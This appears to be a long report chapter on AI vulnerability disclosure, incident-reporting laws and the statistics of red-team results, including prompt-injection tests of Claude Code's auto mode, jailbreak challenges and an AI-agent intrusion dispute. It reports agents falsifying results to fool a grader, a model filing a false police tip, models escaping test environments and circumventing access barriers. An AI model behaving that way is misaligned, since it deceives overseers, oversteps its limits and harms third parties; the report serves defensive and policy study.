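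Legal protection is less common. In a safe harbour clause, a company promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. Piao and colleagues found such clauses in 67% of policies that mention AI vulnerabilities and 18% of those that do not. Only about a fifth of all 264 companies, including those with no policy, offered such a clause. The promise does not bind prosecutors or other companies, and possessing some evidence is illegal. FLARE-AI therefore has reporters state early on whether a report involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, FLARE-AI directs them to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report.

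Developers have made the least progress on sharing reports with each other. Eight of the 12 reporting systems, including those of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have some process for coordinating with other organisations. Yet Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, even when the same flaw could affect both. FLARE-AI avoids this problem by letting the researcher send the report to every affected developer, but the researcher still has to work out which developers are affected.

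### The dispute between Cathedral and Anthropic

Clear rules matter most when a test reaches real data. In October 2026 Cathedral, a security start-up, told Anthropic that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems. Former members of the disbanded US Department of Government Efficiency founded the company, which sells AI security tools to federal agencies and businesses.

Cathedral's AI agents got in through vulnerabilities in an outside supplier's business software. The two sides' versions appear in 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the *Washington Post*'s reporting, and in Tangermann's *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (2026).

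| Question | Cathedral | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How long did it take? | Less than 12 hours | Cathedral first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software |
| What did the agents reach? | Meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages about advanced models | Limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, with some business contacts and basic account records, but no customer conversations with Claude, AI system code or model weights |
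| Did Cathedral follow the rules? | It kept access to data to an absolute minimum, in line with good research practice | It did not fully follow the bounty rules or disclose everything it did |
| How serious was it? | A warning to US companies that ordinary business software can endanger the most advanced organisations | Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security |

The two companies' accounts are largely compatible. The 12 hours may cover only the successful route, and a "limited" set of systems can still contain salaries and private messages. Each company also has a reason to favor its own version, since Cathedral sells protection against such attacks and Anthropic has a reputation to protect.

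Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report at the newspaper's invitation. According to 凤凰网, he considered the problem real and significant. He said every company struggles with the risks of connected outside software, but thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

This was an incident, even though the intruders reported it themselves, because the agents obtained protected data. Anthropic closed the access routes, disabled the software until the supplier confirmed a fix and informed federal officials. It told the newspaper that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral's report and that it cut off access the same day. Outsiders cannot work out how long detection took without the times of the first entry and the first alert.

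The disagreement over the rules is harder to judge, because the published accounts do not identify the rule that Cathedral allegedly broke. Comparing its agents' logs with Anthropic's and the supplier's could show whether Cathedral had disclosed everything. Permission is a separate problem, because a company can invite researchers to test its own systems but normally cannot consent on behalf of a supplier. A bounty programme should therefore specify whether connected services are in scope, and require testers to stop once they have proved access, which usually takes only one harmless record.

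### What to publish and what to withhold

Publishing technical details lets other developers test their own products and lets independent researchers check whether a claimed fix works. It also makes it harder for a developer to play down a serious problem. But anyone may be able to use a published jailbreak by pasting it into a chat window, while turning a description of an ordinary software flaw into an attack often takes skill.

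Withholding details can also work better for hosted AI services than for ordinary software. Attackers can often find the original weakness in a program by comparing it before and after a patch, but they cannot do this with a change on the maker's servers. The maker can also update every customer at once, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak, so customers don't need an extra 30 days to install the fix.

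Once a product is fixed, publishing the details of the attack does little harm to its users, though it can still endanger users of similar products. Aim hoped that publication would alert other makers whose products had the same weakness, but it could also alert attackers. Developers cannot repair copies of a model that people already run on their own computers, so there may never be a safe date to publish a working attack on such a model.

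A researcher can separate what most defenders need from what an attacker would copy.

| Useful in a public report | Better sent only to affected makers |
|---|---|
| Affected products, versions, settings and dates | The exact text or program used in the attack |
| What an attacker needs and what the user has to do | Steps for getting past each defence |
| What the attack can reach | Harmful answers or private data obtained |
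| Number of tries and successes, before and after the fix | Variants that still work |
| Signs to look for in logs, and permissions to withdraw | Test cases for checking a repair |

For an invented vulnerability in an email assistant, the public part might read:

> Hidden text in an incoming email can make the assistant send attachments to an outside address when the user asks for a summary. This worked in 12 of 40 tries with default settings, and in none of 40 after the maker's update. Operators should search for attachments sent to new addresses soon after the assistant read an outside email. Requiring approval for new recipients blocks the attack. The maker and CERT have the full test cases.

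An operator could use this to search old records and change a setting the same day. A skilled attacker would learn that the approach is worth trying, but would still have to write the text. The counts are more informative than the word "fixed", because 40 failures in a row are still compatible with a success rate of up to about 7%. Giving CERT the test cases as well lets other makers check their own products without depending on a competitor to warn them.

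## Why companies stay silent, and what reporting laws require

A company that discovers a successful attack on its AI system may be the only party besides the attacker that knows. Unless a law requires the company to report the attack, it can keep the attack secret.

### Why silence does not give a company away

Economic theory suggests that this kind of secrecy should end on its own. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) each showed that customers should treat a seller's silence as bad news if they know the seller has information and they can check whatever it reveals.

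Suppose four AI providers had 0, 1, 5 and 20 successful attacks last year. The provider with none publishes its record. Customers then expect about nine attacks from each of the other three, so the provider with one attack looks better if it publishes too. That raises the average for the remaining two to 12.5, so the provider with five also publishes. Customers then know that the silent provider had the most attacks.

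The argument fails when outsiders cannot tell whether a company has anything to reveal, as Dye (1985) showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*. Suppose the severity of a company's attacks is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the company has a chance q of knowing it. A company that knows will publish only if the truth is better than what customers assume about silent companies. If customers assume a severity of c, and are right on average, then

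c = [(1 − q) × ½ + q(1 − c) × (1 + c)/2] / [(1 − q) + q(1 − c)]

The first term in the numerator covers companies that don't know, whose average severity is ½. The second covers companies that know and hide it, whose average severity is halfway between c and 1. Solving for c gives the share of companies that know and stay silent.

| Chance that a company knows | Which companies that know stay silent |
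|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 90% | The worst 24% |
| 50% | The worst 41% |
| 10% | The worst 49% |

Even a 10% chance that a company honestly doesn't know it was attacked lets the worst quarter of companies stay silent. Ignorance is a believable excuse for not reporting attacks on AI systems, since Anthropic took about seven months to find one incident in its own security tests. The excuse is more believable from a company with poor monitoring, so that company has less reason to improve its monitoring. The chain of disclosures may not even start, because a company that has had no attacks usually cannot prove it.

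Evidence from ordinary cyberattacks fits this model. *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that listed US companies disclosed with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later revealed. In the month an attack was discovered, share values fell by about 0.7% for disclosed attacks and 3.6% for withheld ones, which suggests that companies hide the more serious attacks. But investors may also have been reacting to the concealment, and the study could not include attacks that stayed secret.

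### What a company loses by speaking

A public report can help customers sue. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on interviews with more than 60 people who work on data breaches. It finds that lawyers often tell investigators not to write a full report, because the other side in a lawsuit might obtain it. Fear of lawsuits can therefore leave even the company's own engineers without a full account of what happened.

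A company that reports incidents also risks its reputation, especially if competitors with similar problems say nothing. Customers may then choose a competitor because it has reported no incidents.

When a developer discloses an incident, most of the benefit goes to others. If disclosure costs the developer $2 million and saves 20 other companies $300,000 each, those companies save $6 million in total while the developer takes a loss. OpenAI's disclosure in July, for example, led Anthropic to search 141,006 test runs, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, and discover break-ins by its own models.

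Some companies disclose anyway, as Hugging Face did within days of the July intrusion. Silence would have left its users exposed and might have harmed the company more later.

### Do disclosure duties reduce harm?

The best-known evidence comes from US state laws that require companies to tell people when their personal data is stolen. States adopted these laws at different times, so *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) could compare changes in states with a law to changes in states that did not yet have one. The study used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 and controlled for lasting differences between states and for national trends. The laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

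The true effect could be larger or smaller. Many victims never complain or never learn how the thief got their details. A notification letter may also make people check their accounts and report thefts they would have missed, which would hide part of the benefit. And states may have adopted other measures against identity theft at about the same time.

A newer study, of mining, found larger effects. A 2010 US law required listed mining companies to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett (2017), in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*, compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners did not have to file such reports. Relative to the comparison group, citations for safety violations fell by 11%, injuries by 13% and productivity by about 0.9%. The records were already on a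 government website, so the improvement probably came from drawing investors' and managers' attention to them. The mines reported their own injuries, and some may have become less willing to do so.

Both studies concern information that reached the public or the people affected. Most of the new AI laws instead require reports to go to an official who keeps them confidential. The studies' results may not apply to these reports, because customers and investors who never see a report cannot respond to it by leaving or selling. A confidential report can have an effect only through what the regulator does with it.

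### Confidential reporting in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own crews, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by funding the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew use it to report mistakes and dangerous situations. NASA runs the system because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA's analysts can call the reporter with questions, then remove names and other identifying details before adding the report to a public database. They receive roughly 100,000 reports a year.

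Reporters also get some protection from penalties. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime, no accident and no lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years
- the pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it.

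An AI version of the aviation reporting system could collect the near misses and small incidents that companies now keep to themselves, and MITRE's confidential exchange already does part of this. But protection from penalties would give AI developers less reason to report than it gives pilots, who report partly because the FAA regularly suspends licences. Developers face few penalties for an attack on their systems. They worry more about lawsuits and lost customers, and a regulator cannot protect them from either.

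Aviation's system is also designed for individuals. An AI engineer who sees an alert dismissed may want to report it against the employer's wishes. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law on advanced AI, bars developers from retaliating against covered employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. An engineer who reports an ordinary prompt injection would probably not qualify for this protection.

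Confidential reports cannot replace notices to victims. A pilot's near miss usually leaves nobody who needs to change a password.

### The rules in December 2026

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

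The EU's code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, sets deadlines for this duty. A provider that signs it agrees to send a first report within two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for the other harms. The code is voluntary, but the Act's duty also applies to providers that have not signed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

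Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, covers developers of "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changing or stealing them, if this results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from certain dangerous actions by a model
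- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same four categories but has a shorter deadline. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers have no duty under it until it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

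The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data on any system. A company that decides how to use the data must report a breach unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A supplier that only processes the data, as many AI providers do for business customers, must alert the customer, who is responsible for any report.

| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | GDPR |
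|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of models with systemic risk | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models | Companies that control personal data |
| Trigger | A serious incident | A critical safety incident | A critical safety incident | A breach likely to put people at risk |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
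| Who sees the report | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services, which may pass it to other authorities | An office in the Department of Financial Services, which may pass it to other authorities | The data protection authority; affected people also get a notice if the risk is high |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 2% of worldwide turnover or €10 million, whichever is higher |

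The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August 2026. A separate duty to report serious incidents covers high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring. That duty will have little practical effect until the rules for those systems start to apply, which for some uses will be in December 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed relaxing the GDPR's duty to report data breaches, so that organizations would have 96 hours to report and would have to report only breaches that create a high risk.

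US states have their own data-breach laws, which cover fewer types of data. Since January 2026, California has required companies to tell residents within 30 days of discovering that someone has obtained certain unencrypted data, such as a name with a Social Security number. If the breach affects more than 500 residents, the company must send a copy of the notice to the attorney general, who publishes it. Customers can sue for damages if a company breaks this law.

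The public will learn much less from the AI laws. Members of the public can file reports through the state's reporting page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, but they cannot use public records requests to obtain developers' reports in California or New York. California will publish anonymous, combined information each year from 2027, as the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) explains, and New York will do so from 2028. If only two or three developers report in a year, officials may have to leave out most details to keep those developers anonymous.

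The state penalties are small for the companies they apply to. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined, and $1 million is less than 0.2% of that. Smaller frontier developers must report but face no fine if they don't. The advocacy group ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. If a company thinks it has a 20% chance of being caught, a $1 million fine costs it $200,000 on average, which may be far less than the cost of admitting a serious attack.

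Illinois is the third state with such a law. Its governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists incident reporting among the law's subjects.

### An invented theft of model weights

A large private company in California offers a model in the United States and Europe. The model was trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and the company has signed the EU code. On 4 January 2027, thieves use a stolen password to copy the model's weights. An alert on 11 January leads staff to investigate, and at noon on 13 January they confirm that the weights have left the company. The thieves took no customer data, and nobody has been hurt.

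| Rule | Must the company report the theft? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Yes, because the code lists the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach | 18 January |
| SB 53 | No, because nobody has died or been injured | None |
| RAISE Act | No, for the same reason | None |
| GDPR | Only if the weights contain personal data and the theft is likely to put people at risk | 16 January |
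| California's data-breach law | No, because the thieves took none of the listed data | None |

The company therefore has to report a theft in California to officials in Brussels but not to the state's own emergency office. Even if the model is worth billions of dollars, the theft does not meet the $1 billion threshold, because that threshold covers damage from certain actions by the model, such as an unsupervised cyberattack, and here people stole the weights. Both states also exclude a fall in the value of a company's shares, as New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) specifies for New York.

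Even the European duty is less certain for a company that has not signed the code. The Act's own definition of a serious incident does not mention stolen weights, so the company could argue that the theft has not yet caused serious harm to property or anything else. The GDPR might also require a report. European data protection authorities concluded in 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, since someone may be able to extract some of that data from it. The company would have to judge within three days whether such extraction is likely.

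If someone used the stolen copy in June to plan an attack that injured people, the theft would become a critical safety incident in both states. But California's 15 days would begin only when the developer discovered the connection, and it might never see the evidence because the stolen copy runs on someone else's computers. A report at the time of the theft would have given the authorities five more months to look for the thieves and warn likely targets.

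If the thieves had also copied users' conversations, the GDPR would almost certainly require the company to report the theft by 16 January. The company would also have to notify the users if the conversations contained, for example, medical details. Stolen conversations can therefore create a clearer duty to report than a stolen model, even though they are worth much less.

### When the clock starts

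These deadlines run from when the company learns of the incident, not from the start of the attack. California's starts on the day the developer discovers a critical safety incident. The GDPR's starts when the company becomes aware of the breach, which European regulators interpret as being reasonably certain that it happened. New York has a stricter rule, set out in New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026). Its 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company cannot delay the deadline by putting off a formal decision.

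In September 2026, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, announced its first notification of a breach carried out by an AI agent. According to *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (Markovic, 2026), the agent scanned files for weaknesses, logged in to a company's network and searched an application until it found a flaw. It used the flaw to change personal records and reach invoice data.

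Under the GDPR, the company that the agent attacked had to report the breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. The developer of the agent's model had no such duty because it did not control the stolen data. Yet the developer may hold the best records of what the agent did, and its other customers may face the same attacker. The AEPD's deputy director, Francisco Pérez Bes, cautioned that the facts came only from the victim's notification and needed more analysis. He also said that the use of a particular model did not mean that anyone had compromised the model or its provider.

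In the Spanish case, the AI system was the attacker's tool and not necessarily a target. Even so, the case shows that a broad reporting duty can alert a regulator to a new kind of attack before anyone has written a law about it. A broad duty also produces many minor reports. Spain received 2,765 breach notifications in 2025, according to BABL AI's *Spain Logs Nearly 2,800 Personal Data Breach Notifications in 2025* (2026). Monthly figures from the AEPD (2026) show 518 in June 2026 alone, of which companies rated 324 as low in severity and only four as very high. California's narrow definition avoids the work of sorting through minor reports, but it would have excluded the Spanish case because nobody was injured.

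A deadline does not guarantee a prompt report either. apd.cat's *On April 2, the AEPD learned of the leak* describes a 2025 breach at the AEPD itself. Someone who received other people's files by mistake told the AEPD the same day, 2 April, but the agency did not file a notification until 9 September, 160 days later.

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. No reporting deadline applied. The police had marked the tip as spam, and they called the two months that Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable", according to Fortune. Anthropic disclosed this and other unintended actions on real websites in October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*.

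No outside attacker was involved, so this was a control incident rather than an attack. It caused no known injury or data breach, and none of the duties in the table seems to cover it. The police and anyone the tip might have implicated had an obvious interest in knowing that it was false, but these laws protect neither. A 72-hour deadline from discovery might not have helped much, because it would have limited only the delay between discovery and reporting. If most of the two months passed before anyone at Anthropic noticed the tip, only better monitoring could have shortened the delay.

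A victim's reporting deadline can depend on when someone else detects the attack. Lowenstein Sandler points out that at least some of the organisations Claude broke into learned of it only from Anthropic, months after the earliest activity. If one of them had held Europeans' personal data, its 72-hour reporting period would probably not have started until then. The firm suggests that companies ask their AI suppliers to agree by contract to notify them of incidents that reach the companies' systems. This would not help victims such as the Philadelphia police, who had no contract with Anthropic.

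### Successful attacks that none of these rules covers

Many attacks succeed without causing one of the listed harms or exposing personal data. None of the rules compared here would normally require a report in these cases:

| Successful attack | Why no duty applies |
|---|---|
| A jailbreak produces instructions for a weapon, but nobody is known to have used them | There is no harm yet |
| A prompt injection leaks a company's product designs | The designs are not personal data |
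| A competitor trains a model on another model's answers | No weights or personal data leave the provider |
| An attacker poisons an assistant's memory, and staff find the false note before it has any effect | There is no harm or data breach |
| Thieves copy the weights of a model that is not available in Europe | Both states require a death or injury |

The state laws also cover developers based on how much computing they used, not on what their models can do. More efficient training can produce a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and California encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving such models. The state laws also don't cover a business that builds an assistant on another company's model, even if the business's own mistake let the attacker in.

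The July intrusion at Hugging Face would be a hard case under SB 53. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody was injured. Some agents falsified results to fool a grader, which might count as deception against the developer. OpenAI could argue that the deception did not show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Since reports are confidential, outsiders cannot normally tell whether a developer in this position has filed one.

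*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) concludes that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. On 18 November, the state proposed expanding incident reporting, but the proposal is not yet law. It followed what *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes as dozens of recent cases in which models escaped their test environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms. Lawmakers could cover the hypothetical theft by removing the requirement that stolen weights lead to death or injury.

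## Published failure rates and claims of zero successful attacks

Developers seldom publish the attacks that succeed against their customers, but several publish how often attacks succeed in tests. A buyer may have to choose between a company that reports a failure rate of 31.5% and one that reports no figure. Other companies report that no attack succeeded. How much that result proves depends on how many times the testers tried and which attacks they used.

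### What zero successes in n attempts shows

Suppose testers attack a system n times and fail every time. The success rate may be zero, or it may just be low enough for n failures in a row to be unsurprising. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of no successes is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

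Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

When all n attempts in a test fail, the upper 95% bound on the success rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 failures, for example, the bound is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, testers would see 300 straight failures less than 5% of the time. The rule slightly overstates the bound in small tests, giving 30% for ten attempts when the exact figure is 26%.

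The true rate may be far lower than the bound, so the bound is not an estimate of it. A test with no successful attacks also does not prove that the rate is zero, since a system with a true rate of 0.1% would pass a test of 300 attempts about 74% of the time.

The rule also depends on several assumptions:

- The attempts are independent. Running the same attack ten times may reveal little more than running it once.
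- The attacks in the test resemble the ones that matter. The rule covers bad luck in a sample, but not a sample of the wrong attacks.
- The testers recognise every success. If their checker misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n.
- The testers would have published a bad result too. If the true rate is 1%, a test of 72 independent attempts has a 48% chance of coming out clean. A developer who runs five such tests has a 96% chance of getting at least one clean result to publish.

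### The test of Claude Code's auto mode

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode, in which a classifier approves Claude Code's commands, would become the default. With the announcement, it published a test it had commissioned from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs. The firm used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, each with hidden instructions meant to make the agent do something irreversible, such as sending out private data or committing financial fraud. It ran every scenario ten times on each of three Claude models, and none of the 720 attempts per model succeeded.

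If all 720 runs are independent, the upper bound on each model's attack success rate is 3/720, or 0.42%. If an attack either always works or never works in a given scenario, nine of the ten runs per scenario add no information, and the bound is 3/72, or about 4%.

The lower figure is an upper bound on the average success rate if someone repeated the same 72 scenarios. The higher figure is an upper bound on the share of new scenarios of the same kind in which an attack would reliably work. It matters more to users, because attackers can write new scenarios. This second bound rises to about 6% for attacks that work only one time in ten, because such an attack would fail in all ten runs 35% of the time.

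Other results support treating the scenario as the unit of analysis. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5 operating a computer, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in a single scenario. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, 15 successes would typically have been spread over about nine scenarios.

The 720 failures are also weak evidence about auto mode itself, because the attacks rarely worked without it. Trajectory Labs had tuned them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. With the safeguards switched off, they succeeded against Anthropic's latest models 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models with 720 runs each, two of 2,160 attempts succeeded. An auto mode that blocked nothing would then have had about a 14% chance of recording no successful attacks in 2,160 attempts.

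The attacks did succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's rival programming agent, in 5.83% of runs with automatic review of commands and 19.03% without it. Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of that review shortly before the results came out, which could change the 5.83% figure.

A web browsing test is better evidence that auto mode works. Anthropic ran ten attempts in each of 129 browser environments, using attacks written by professionals.

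| Model (with extended thinking) | Successes without safeguards | Successes with auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% (about 406 of 1,290) | 0.08% (1 of 1,290) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% (about 48 of 1,290) | None |

In this test, the attacks worked until auto mode stopped them. For Opus 5, the upper bound for new environments of the same kind is still about 2.3% (3/129). Anthropic ran the test itself, and when it published the results, it was still setting up a public bounty for direct attacks on Opus 5.

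### A successful attack from outside the test

On 26 August 2026, 12 days after auto mode became the default, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Claude Code running Opus 5 in auto mode. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the main version of the attack succeeded in three of five runs. A second version succeeded in three of five runs in one configuration and four of five in another.

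Rehberger cautioned that these samples are small. The 95% confidence interval for three successes in five runs is about 15% to 95%. Even 15% is well above both bounds from the Trajectory Labs test. If each of Rehberger's runs had only a 0.42% chance of success, the probability of three or more successes in five would be less than one in a million.

Both results can be correct, because the 72 scenarios did not include this attack and probably could not have. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, agrees with a reader that it was not a classic prompt injection, since Claude never obeyed a hidden instruction. If Trajectory Labs had tested 720 prompt-injection scenarios instead of 72, the bound would have fallen to 0.4%, but the test would have been no closer to finding the weakness.

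Rehberger also observed that in a few runs Claude detected the compromise and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked the command. A safeguard that checks for destructive actions can therefore hinder containment, which is another reason to keep the means of stopping an agent outside the agent.

Anthropic closed Rehberger's report as "Informative", meaning it did not treat the attack as a vulnerability to fix. According to Crosley, the company considers auto mode a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee. It does not expect the classifier to catch a determined attacker who combines steps that each look harmless. In its view, the real protection comes from isolating the agent from the rest of the computer and restricting its network access. In early September, Anthropic narrowed what auto mode approves without asking, but did not claim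 the change would have stopped this attack.

Rehberger found it inconsistent to advertise a 0.00% success rate and then treat a successful attack as out of scope. Crosley defends the response as honest and blames the way Anthropic presented the number, which "should never have been marketed as a property of the product."

Anthropic had published the necessary caveats. The August announcement warned that auto mode does not eliminate risk, and an Anthropic engineering article explains that classifiers and training affect what an agent tends to do, not what it can do. But caveats are easily lost. Shortly before the results came out, Cat Wu of Anthropic told a conference audience that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack." The Decoder covered the browser result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Schneier on Security more cautiously concludes that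 nobody can prevent prompt injection in general but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

OpenAI was more cautious about a zero result it reported in September. To test whether its models would break rules without any attacker, it gave them extremely hard hacking tasks with a forbidden shortcut nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, and the newer GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every limit in real use, because the test covered only two planted services. Another test in the same document supports the warning, since Astra tried to get around barriers it met in office tasks, such as access-denied messages, in 19% of runs where it met one.

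### Public attack challenges

A public challenge lets people try attacks that the developer might not have thought of. In February 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval invited readers of Hacker News, a technology forum, to email an AI assistant and trick it into revealing a secret file. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with about 15 lines of instructions that told it never to reveal the file or act on orders in emails. It received 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders in three days, according to *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026). *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) reports that about 2,000 people had made some 6,000 attempts by June, and that none of them obtained the secret.

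The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.05% on the success rate per email, or 0.15% if each sender counts as one attempt, which seems fairer because one person sent 20 variations in four minutes. Both figures are too low because many emails were not a full test. After a few hundred attacks, the assistant began to skip messages that looked like prompt injections, and at around the 500th email it wrote in its memory that this was probably a coordinated security exercise. Irarrázaval restarted it several times. An assistant handling ordinary mail, with one hostile message among hundreds of real ones, would have less reason to be suspicious.

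Most participants also sent only one message. Irarrázaval thinks that a patient attacker who exchanged 20 emails with the assistant would be more dangerous than one who sent 20 variations at once. The challenge tested only whether an email could extract a secret that the assistant's instructions specifically protected, not whether it could make the assistant do some other harm. Willison takes the result as a sign that training against prompt injection is working, but would still not use such an assistant where a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

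Anthropic's jailbreak challenge of February 2025 ended with successful attacks on its jailbreak filters, the Constitutional Classifiers. The company had earlier invited outsiders to attack a prototype, and 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to all the forbidden questions in the test.

Anthropic then opened a newer version to the public for a week, with eight levels of one question each. The defences held for the first few days, but by the end four of the 339 participants had passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

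The first result did not rule out a later universal jailbreak. With no successes among 183 participants, the share of people able to find one could still have been as high as about 1.6%. In the public challenge, 1 in 339 participants (0.3%) found one. If each of the original 183 had the same chance of success, there would be about a 58% chance that all of them failed. The newer version also refused far fewer harmless questions, so it may have been easier to break. The earlier zero applied only to the prototype and the people who attacked it.

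### Why one model has several failure rates

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in June 2026, has at least seven published attack success rates. OpenAI's own figures appear in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The others come from the Trajectory Labs test and two versions of a Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic published Sol's results on the first version, and OpenAI published Sol's result on the second.

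| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempts counted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, attacks typed by the user | 1 | about 0.05% |
| Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | 1 | 3.1% |
| OpenAI, instructions hidden in outside content | 1 | 3.77% |
| Trajectory Labs, Codex with automatic review | 1 | 5.83% |
| Trajectory Labs, Codex without it | 1 | 19.03% |
| Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | 15 | 20.0% |
| Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | 15 | 27.0% |

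The number of attempts explains most of the difference between OpenAI's 3.77% and the 20.0% on the first Gray Swan benchmark. With one attempt, the Gray Swan figure is 3.1%, slightly lower than OpenAI's.

A developer can also get two very different rates from one set of results. When an automated attacker had 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios, 0.56% of its attempts against Claude Opus 5 succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios, or 32.5%. The per-attempt rate is useful for estimating how many hostile emails or web pages will do damage when each gets one chance, while the per-scenario rate is more relevant when a persistent attacker has a particular target.

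On the first Gray Swan benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, a tenth of the rate for Sol. The UK and US government AI institutes and several developers helped to build the benchmark, so this is a fairer comparison than one between two companies' private tests. But it covers only 28 scenarios, so the ratio is imprecise. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and tested the competitors through their public services, which may have had some. Any such safeguards would have favoured the competitors, so they can't explain Opus 5's lead.

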